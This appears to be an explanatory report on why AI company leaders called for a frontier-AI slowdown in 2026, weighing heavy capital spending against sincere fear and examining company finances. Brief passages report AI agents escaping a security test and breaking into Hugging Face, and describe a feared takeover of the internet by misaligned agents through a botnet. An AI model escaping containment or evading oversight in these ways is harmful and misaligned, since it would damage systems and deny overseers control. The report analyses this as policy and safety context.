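# Why AI executives call for a slowdown: heavy spending or sincere fear of AI

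## The calls to slow AI down and the dispute over their motive

In September 2026 the heads of four leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the case on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon added his support. President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings the next day. On 14 September Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the companies' appeal for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as The New Republic reported in *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Much of the argument since then has been about the executives' motive. Some critics say the companies want relief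 from spending they cannot recoup, while other observers think the executives mean what they say.

### What the companies build and what they pay for

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Anthropic sells its models under the name Claude, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. During training, large clusters of specialised chips process vast quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the internal numbers that determine its output. Pretraining, the long first stage, gives a model its general abilities, and later stages shape its behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model for users. A company pays for training before the model has earned anything, whereas the cost of inference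 grows with use.

Both activities need data centres. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and their chips. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build many of these centres and rent them out. A frontier AI company that rents often signs a compute commitment, a contract for computing power years ahead, and usually owes the money whether or not it uses it all. Such contracts can also link rivals. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity, as IBTimes Australia noted in *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, so Amodei and Musk were doing business with each other when they agreed in September.

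The executives' warnings draw on two technical ideas. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. A partial version already exists. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In the full version, AI systems would design and train their successors with little or no human involvement. Sharma reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) that OpenAI says this is not happening today. The fear is that each generation would arrive sooner than the last, leaving researchers less and less time to find out what a model does before it helps to produce the next one.

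### From an option to slow down to a call to slow down

Amodei's essay came after a summer of more cautious proposals. On 4 June Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", by its co-founder Jack Clark and by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm. They wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Quartz (2026) reported that, to make this possible, they wanted a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow down together. Fortune described the post as urging an industrywide pause, which is stronger than the quoted passage.

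Amodei also published an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws. Amodei now wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, a system based on aircraft certification, as The Decoder explained in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

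In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support developing tools to control the speed of automated AI research. Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to pace itself, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). He added that any arrangement must not look like collusion or like regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms. The executives therefore knew of both suspicions well before September.

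The calls became more urgent in the first days of September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling its models responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Six days later, Amodei stopped describing a slowdown as an option and wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

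### Why Amodei changed his mind

Proposals to pause AI development have circulated since 2023, but Amodei writes that they made little sense then because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world on their own or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei now thinks that if a slowdown gave companies even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment work, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. His argument supports a delay only if companies use it for safety work.

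He gives two reasons for acting now. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, which he says is mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Later in the autumn, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, provided some outside evidence for this. It examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to the Associated Press report that WPXI carried as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

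The other reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a group of equally misaligned agents with greater ability. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a personal worry, and his timeline is weaker evidence than METR's measurement.

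### What the September essay proposes

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take adequate time to align and safeguard the models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

The first step is embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. At Anthropic they would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the internal teams that assess risk. They would check whether the company follows its stated training and deployment practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He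 treats this step as the basis for the others because, without an arrangement like this, outsiders would not know whether a company that promised to slow down had done so. Anthropic committed to the step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

In the second step, frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and Amodei says they will need government support. Because legislation takes time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

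In the third, global step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, while recognising how hard it would be to verify compliance. The most ambitious agreement he considers is an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and protect American models from theft, so that the United States would not lose its lead because of a slowdown.

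Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay, but only Altman took on a specific new obligation. He wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", that this had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators. Musk's full post was "Dario is right"; The Times of Israel reproduced both messages in *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026). Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That idea is much narrower than Amodei's, since a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it with his own standards body.

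### Rejection and suspicion

Trump answered from his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* notes that he accepted some guardrails were possible but gave no details. On Monday he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that Amodei was now "pretending" to be an angel. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said several days before the essay appeared that America could not pause because China would not.

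Vance's remark about a Trojan horse was an accusation about motive, and The New Republic took him to mean that large companies hoped to win favourable terms over their competitors. Later in the week he made a different complaint, that executives who believed they were building Frankenstein's monster should stop. Salon discusses this line in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026). David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, likewise told the companies to "go ahead" without waiting for anyone's permission. A sincere executive could reply that a company slowing alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.

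The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So the governments of both leading AI powers, or at least voices close to them, treated the call as a matter of national advantage.

TechRadar pointed out in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of the companies had named a forthcoming model that the initiative would delay, and that pacing could mean an extra week of tests or six months between generations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not think the industry should police itself even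 if Amodei's concern was genuine. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted in June that Anthropic filed confidentially for the share sale shortly before it posted about a pause.

### The November sequel

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then the White House had moved some way towards him, with a voluntary accord that encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He again rejected a full stop as both infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. What he now offered was an outline for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News gives the details in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期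 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Its five principles are these:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it to the public. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models and audit companies. Where a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could halt its release, its training or its internal use under a defined procedure.
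3. Every company covered by the law would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company with a markedly more capable new model would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. This is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

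The fourth principle partly addresses TechRadar's complaint, because it specifies a number of days for a term that previously had none. The second and fifth would apply to models inside a company that no customer has seen. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model.

He argued that a federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeyed it should still be liable for harm caused by its own lack of reasonable care. Both positions matter for judging his motives. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, strongly agreed with both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

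### The two explanations

On one account, frontier AI companies and their backers have spent or promised more on data centres and chips than their revenue can repay, and a slowdown that bound the whole industry would let each of them spend less without falling behind the others. On this account, the talk of danger is a pretext for seeking that slowdown.

On the other account, the executives believe that AI is improving faster than anyone can learn to control it, and that this could end in catastrophe. They appeal to governments and rivals because they expect that if one company slowed down alone, it would lose its lead and the danger would remain.

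## The argument from capital spending, and how to test it

Commentators were already attributing the calls for a slowdown to the cost of AI before stock markets reopened on the Monday after Amodei's September essay. They assume different degrees of financial trouble, and their explanations fit different companies.

### How its proponents put it

张 gave one of the clearest versions of this argument in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI and Anthropic owe their high valuations to being ahead, and slowing down would give competitors time to catch up, so 张 asked why they would call for it. 张's preferred explanation was that they were managing investors' expectations before their initial public offerings (IPOs) and giving themselves the option of cutting capital spending later. 张 reasoned that investors would react better to a company that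 was slowing down for safety than to one that could no longer afford to continue.

A commentary on ynet, an Israeli news site, describes a similar gain. A company that sells shares to the public must open its books and explain why it burns so much cash while profits are still some way off. If it slows down for safety, it can present missed targets and enormous spending as responsible caution. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* reports a related argument from Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash. He wrote that the companies could pass off a slowdown they cannot control as a deliberate choice. This was one of his four reasons for calling the executives self-serving. The other three, which don't depend on what the companies spend, were that chatbots will never match general human intelligence, that a slowdown favours the market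 leaders, and that talk of dangerous power creates excitement before a share sale.

In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of Savvi AI, said that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, yet most corporate customers come nowhere near using what the advanced models can do. She argued that a company therefore makes more money by selling the models it has, which matters more as public investors begin to examine its accounts. A slowdown also helps the leading American companies, in her view, because it invites regulation of cheaper competitors, namely of Chinese models and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

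Li Yuhua's commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), considers each company separately. OpenAI fits the argument from spending most closely. In 2025 it launched Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, and Li doubts that its models will earn money as fast as construction uses it up. It needs time to recover its capital without losing its lead. In Li's view, Anthropic could not withstand a general fall in demand for AI, but longer intervals between models would let the current versions of Claude earn for longer. Musk's xAI is behind and would get a chance to catch up, while his company SpaceX kept renting out computing power. On this account, the need to recoup capital would mainly explain OpenAI's support for a slowdown, and the other companies have different commercial reasons.

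Two more publications connected the calls with money in broader terms. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. The South Korean article *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026) reported that The Wall Street Journal's analysis of 14 September described a collision between technical progress, safety and business interests. The Korean article also said that if competition eased, the companies could cut their huge training costs and keep the revenue from services already on sale.

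In Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, sceptics say that the rising cost of computing power gives OpenAI and Anthropic a financial reason to delay going public. A company could postpone its share sale and still train new models at full speed, so this claim needs separate evidence from the claim that spending motivates calls for a slowdown.

### The premises

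In its strong form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On their present course, frontier AI companies cannot recoup what they are spending on data centres, chips and training.
2. A slowdown across the industry would ease this problem.
3. The executives know this and call for a slowdown because of it.
4. Therefore finance, and not fear of AI, explains the calls.

Critics and boosters disagree about whether the companies can recoup their spending. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI, describes critics pointing to losses and the gap between capex and revenue, while boosters point to fast-growing revenue and Anthropic's first profitable quarter. Mikhailov's version of the argument requires only that the next model be a worse investment than selling the present one, which could be true even if the companies are not in trouble. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson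 (2026), who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, maintains that the industry needs all the computing power under construction, but he still thinks a slowdown would be useful to the companies. If he is right, the first premise is false, but the companies still have a commercial motive.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what slows down. Fewer training runs would save money on training but would not cancel a commitment to pay for compute. A slowdown could also lower the companies' valuations. 张 quotes the CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa, who observed that these valuations depend heavily on continued progress at the frontier, especially with open-weight models close behind. A company might then save money on its next model but raise less when it sells shares.

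Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference in June that training models was an extremely capital-intensive business and that public markets were well suited to financing it, according to 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*. Anthropic published its post about slowing or pausing AI on the same day. The timing may suggest a link, and her remarks show that Anthropic's leaders had the cost in mind, but they don't show that the cost led to the post. She was explaining how the company might raise money for more computing power, which would be an odd thing to emphasise if it planned to need less.

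The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Even if the companies are losing money, a slowdown would help them and the executives know it, the executives might still be afraid of what they are building. People often have two reasons for doing something, and either may be enough on its own. A critic who says the motive is finance rather than fear has to show that these executives would have kept quiet if their companies had money to spare. Neither 张 nor the ynet commentary goes that far. 张 accepts that safety and commerce need not exclude each other, and the ynet piece ends by describing executives who manoeuvre between a sincere commitment to safety and the needs of business survival.

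The critic also has to rule out commercial motives unrelated to data-centre spending. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, adding that doing so was "simply good business". He reasoned that customers want predictable models and that a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits. Both reasons would apply even to a company that had already recouped its spending.

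Heavy spending can even support the opposite prediction. *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives the scale of investment as a reason to doubt that any slowdown will happen. It cites an estimate that major AI companies issued about $320 billion in bonds in 2026. Companies that borrow this much may want relief, or they may need to keep growing to satisfy their lenders, and the size of the debt doesn't show which.

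### Four relations between belief and interest

Altman's explanation for putting off OpenAI's share sale may have been a pretext. In September he told Fortune that, given everything happening with safety, it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. But OpenAI had earlier indicated that it was unlikely to be ready until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, and 정 recalls a New York Times report from June that the company was considering a delay because of its valuation. Safety was a pretext if OpenAI had already decided to wait because of its valuation, but a real reason if Altman was still undecided and the summer's security incidents persuaded him.

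People with a motivated belief hold it sincerely, but partly because it is convenient. This makes motivated belief harder to detect than lying. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh writes that Anthropic's staff justify staying at the frontier by saying that its competitors would be worse leaders. This gives them an incentive to think badly of those competitors, since a kinder view would make their own work harder to defend. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving. The letter is good evidence that convenience can shape belief at Anthropic, but the belief it describes is a reason to race. Critics who say that convenience also produced the call to slow down need separate evidence.

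A sincere belief can also be good for business, and Thompson sees pacing this way. He thinks concern about safety motivates it, though he rejects the philosophy behind that concern and so is unlikely to be making excuses for Amodei. He also argues that models have improved so rapidly that several problems have built up for the companies, and that slower improvement would reduce them. In June he had similarly argued that Anthropic's safety rhetoric was genuine and also convenient for its business aims.

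Finally, people can hold a belief against their interest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over fears that the company and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, as Hindustan Times reported. Coxon's resignation is the stronger evidence, because nobody had asked Thomas to make the sacrifice he described. Their behaviour shows that some people close to the technology are sincerely afraid, but it is weaker evidence about Amodei or Altman, because neither Coxon nor Thomas is an executive.

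On Thompson's reading, the companies would gain from the slowdown whether or not their leaders believed in the danger, so the gain cannot prove that the leaders are insincere. The same reasoning applies to the companies' critics. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever had the strongest model at the time. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports his estimate that his institute's own model is about six months behind the leaders. Bellamy has an obvious interest in preventing a freeze, but he may still be right about its effects.

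A bad motive does not make a warning false. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what Altman hoped to gain by discussing it. The ynet commentary treats economics as the main driver of the calls for a slowdown, but it also describes the ability of advanced models to evade supervision as a tangible threat. Burry argues that there is nothing to fear because language models will not acquire real reasoning ability. Whether he is right depends on what the models can do, not on the executives' finances. A sincere warning can still be wrong. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) says the experts who warn of catastrophe may be spectacularly wrong, exaggerating for relevance or funding, or right. The last two possibilities can overlap, since an expert might exaggerate and still be right about the direction.

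### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked in federal regulation, used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe moral and commercial backers who want the same rule. His example was laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups did not have to meet or approve of each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help keep it in force. Yandle argued that regulation with both kinds of support is more likely to pass and last.

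In the dispute over AI, campaigners such as Max Tegmark, who has spent years warning about the technology, resemble the Baptists, and investors who would like a cheaper race resemble the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because a company can employ both, and one executive can have both motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* comes close to describing Amodei this way, granting that he may have some benevolent intentions but arguing that established companies such as Anthropic would gain massively.

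In Yandle's model, the Baptists can be sincere even though bootleggers support them, but the model suggests that the two groups will want different things. Baptists who want less drinking on Sundays should also want the police to arrest bootleggers, and the bootleggers will not. Similarly, someone who fears AI should want limits on powerful models inside the leading companies, including unreleased ones. Someone who wants protection from competition or savings will be content with rules that burden competitors, or that reduce the cost of the race without letting outsiders inspect the leaders' work.

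### Why either motive leads to a call for coordination

Anthropic's request for a joint slowdown makes sense whether the motive is heavy spending or sincere fear of AI. Critics often treat the request as evidence that the fear is insincere, asking why Anthropic does not simply stop if the danger is real.

虎嗅网 describes the companies' financial position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all held back. Suppose two companies each lose $2 billion a year if both race and break even if both slow down. If only one slows down, it loses $5 billion because customers leave, and the other gains $3 billion. Each company therefore races, because racing limits its loss to $2 billion if its competitor races and earns it $3 billion if its competitor slows down. Both end up losing money, and only an agreement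 that binds them both can prevent this.

Now suppose that the executives care only about safety. Say the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both companies race, 9% if one slows alone and 4% if both slow. An executive who slows alone reduces the risk by one percentage point and gives up influence over whichever company takes the lead. A joint slowdown reduces the risk by six points, and both companies keep their positions. The figures are invented, but a frightened executive who expects competitors to carry on has good reason to seek an agreement. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a precedent for the worry about competitive pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus when it hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

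The legal part of the request also fits both accounts. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI, which he called a duopoly, wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. But an agreement between two dominant sellers to improve their products more slowly is legally risky whatever its purpose. Within days of the September announcements, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal deal to slow development, WKAR reports. A company would want protection from such a suit whether it was trying to save money or prevent a catastrophe.

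Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that it makes economic sense to push the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it, and he expects the pace to moderate on its own. If so, companies can spend less without publicly calling for a slowdown, which weakens the argument from capital spending. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the lender Credibly, thought that a company that pulled back would lose ground to competitors that kept pushing. The argument is strongest if Jiang is right, because only then does a company that wants to save money need its competitors to slow down too.

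### Weighing the evidence

A piece of evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable on that explanation. The usual way to express this is with odds, using a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ probability of the evidence under explanation B)

Someone might judge that executives would ask for a coordinated slowdown with probability 0.8 under the spending explanation and also 0.8 under the fear explanation. Because the two probabilities are equal, the request would not change the odds between the explanations, even if it looks suspicious. But suppose a company quietly cancelled orders for data centres in the month of its public warning. If this had probability 0.6 under the spending explanation and 0.2 under the fear explanation, the odds in favour of spending would triple. A reader who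 began with even odds would move to three to one, or 75%. A reader who began with odds of one to four for spending would move to three to four, or about 43%, and would still think fear the better explanation.

Several commentators cite the approaching share sales, but a reader should count that fact as evidence only once. The probabilities are matters of judgement, and people who use the method may still disagree about them. But the method requires a critic to say how likely the same fact would be if the executives were sincere.

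Executives could both want relief from spending and sincerely fear AI, so it is safer to consider all four combinations of these motives than to treat them as rivals, as the calculation above does. Suppose a reader starts by giving each combination a 25% chance, and thinks the cancelled orders have a 60% probability if the executives want relief from spending and 20% if they do not, whether or not they fear AI.

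| What moves the executives | Chance before | Probability of cancelled orders | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from spending only | 25% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Fear only | 25% | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Both | 25% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Neither | 25% | 0.2 | 12.5% |

The chance that relief from spending plays some part rises from 50% to 75%, while the chance that fear plays some part stays at 50%. So strong evidence of a financial motive can leave the case for sincerity unchanged. To weaken that case, a critic needs evidence that would be surprising if the executive were afraid, such as private messages in which the executive laughs at the company's own warnings.

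### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ most clearly in their pure forms, in which the executives want only financial relief or are moved only by fear.

| Evidence | If relief from spending explains the calls | If fear of AI explains the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Calls follow funding trouble, rising losses or the approach of a share sale | Calls follow jumps in capability or dangerous incidents, and milder warnings go back years |
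| Private statements | Executives discuss savings as a reason for the campaign and show little worry about AI | Executives give the same warnings to staff and friends as to the public |
| Rich and cash-poor companies | Companies short of cash push hardest, and rich ones have little reason to join | Support depends on what leaders believe and have seen, whatever their company's finances |
| Cuts in spending | Companies cancel or postpone data centres and renegotiate compute commitments | Companies delay risky training and move people and chips to safety work, even if total spending does not fall |
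| Laws sought | Joint limits on expensive training, with weak inspection of the leading companies | Inspection and binding limits that also cover the companies' own unreleased models |

Timing is weak evidence for either explanation, because money and danger both became more pressing in the same summer. Anthropic published its June post three days after filing for a share sale. Less than a week later, OpenAI announced its own filing on the same day that Altman and Pachocki wrote that there should ultimately be a global body able to help slow AI development, according to Hindustan Times. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Supporters of either explanation can therefore cite a nearby event. Older statements are slightly better evidence. Alberto, who considers Amodei mostly honest, points out that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about.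 This counts against the idea that Amodei invented the danger in 2026, but it does not explain why he waited until September to say that the industry must slow down.

Private statements can expose a pretext but not motivated belief, since people who have persuaded themselves will say the same things in private. A better test for motivated belief is whether a company's view of what is safe stays the same when it no longer serves the company's interests. Zarkesh expects each company's preferences about regulation to follow its competitive interests to some degree, and worries that Anthropic would find it hard to support a mechanism that made it lose its market position. If a company's view of what is safe changes whenever its market position does, convenience is probably influencing that view.

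The comparison between rich and cash-poor companies is limited because there are only a few frontier AI companies, and they differ in their leaders' temperaments as well as in cash. A rich company may also want a slowdown for some other commercial reason, so its support for one would weaken the argument from capital spending but would not show that its leaders are afraid.

Actions are generally better evidence of a belief than statements, provided that they would be too expensive for someone without the belief to imitate. Such an action is called a costly signal. If a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to a company and delaying a model costs $3 billion, an executive who does not believe in the danger will refuse, while one who does may think the delay worth the price. If the delay costs only $500 million, both will accept, so the delay is weak evidence of sincerity. The relevant cost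 is what remains after subtracting whatever the company gains or would have lost anyway. OpenAI gave up little by postponing a share sale that it already expected to postpone, and a company that delays a model because it cannot pay for the training gives up nothing.

Karpf (2026) applies a test of this kind in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when he remarks that Amodei is very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The failure to delay is some evidence that Amodei is insincere. But a sincere chief executive might also go ahead, believing that Anthropic has to stay rich and competitive to influence the industry. If the chance of going ahead were 0.95 for an insincere executive and 0.7 for a sincere one, the odds of insincerity would rise by a factor of about 1.4, far less than Karpf's remark suggests. The companies already control their own research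 schedules and release calendars, as TechRadar observed in September. If a company held back a model that it could afford to train and that its competitors were likely to match, this would cost it much more than any of the September statements did, and so would be a stronger signal of sincerity.

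## Whether AI companies can recoup what they are spending

The argument that AI executives call for a slowdown because of heavy spending starts from the premise that frontier AI companies cannot recoup what they spend. This could mean that they lack the cash to pay their bills when they fall due, or that they fail to earn back their investment over a longer period. A company with patient investors can keep paying its bills for years even if its plan never earns the investment back.

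### Who owes what

Hyperscalers account for most of the capital spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, including about $220 billion by Amazon and about $200 billion by Google. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because other firms delivered capacity to it late.

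All four have large profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and retail. Google and Meta also train their own models and can use those profits to pay for it. Even so, the spending has begun to exceed the cash coming in. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, was negative for a second straight quarter at Alphabet, Google's parent, and stood at minus $42.4 billion at Amazon. It also reports that Meta planned to raise nearly $100 billion by selling stock. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers' capex could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. They can keep spending, but they will need money from lenders and shareholders.

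Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing capacity, so their compute commitments and the hyperscalers' capital spending often pay for the same machines. Adding the two totals would count those machines twice.

Renting out computing power also leaves the owner exposed if the customer cannot pay. The software company Oracle had $129.5 billion of debt at the end of May and was relying on OpenAI to buy $300 billion of computing power, according to Zitron's *The AI Industry Is Losing*. Musk's xAI is in a different position because it belongs to SpaceX, which earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet. SpaceX borrowed $40 billion for chips, and Musk said that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres.

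### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in the autumn of 2026 to sell shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier and slightly above the $16.8 billion the company had previously told investors. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

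Over the same two quarters, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed mainly the $5.0 billion it spent on computing power rented under short-term deals, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

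Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but this is a poor measure of whether the business makes money. About $94.3 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are debts that later turn into shares. When its valuation rose, the recorded size of those debts rose too, though no cash left the company.

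Anthropic's finished models earn a good deal of money, and most of it goes into developing the next ones. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it spent $2.38 billion of this on serving customers and at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. After paying to serve customers, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and fees to the partners that resell Claude reduced this to 66 cents.

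In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The total was almost the same at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's flotation and a private placement brought in $107.3 billion in November, though some of this went to existing shareholders who were selling.

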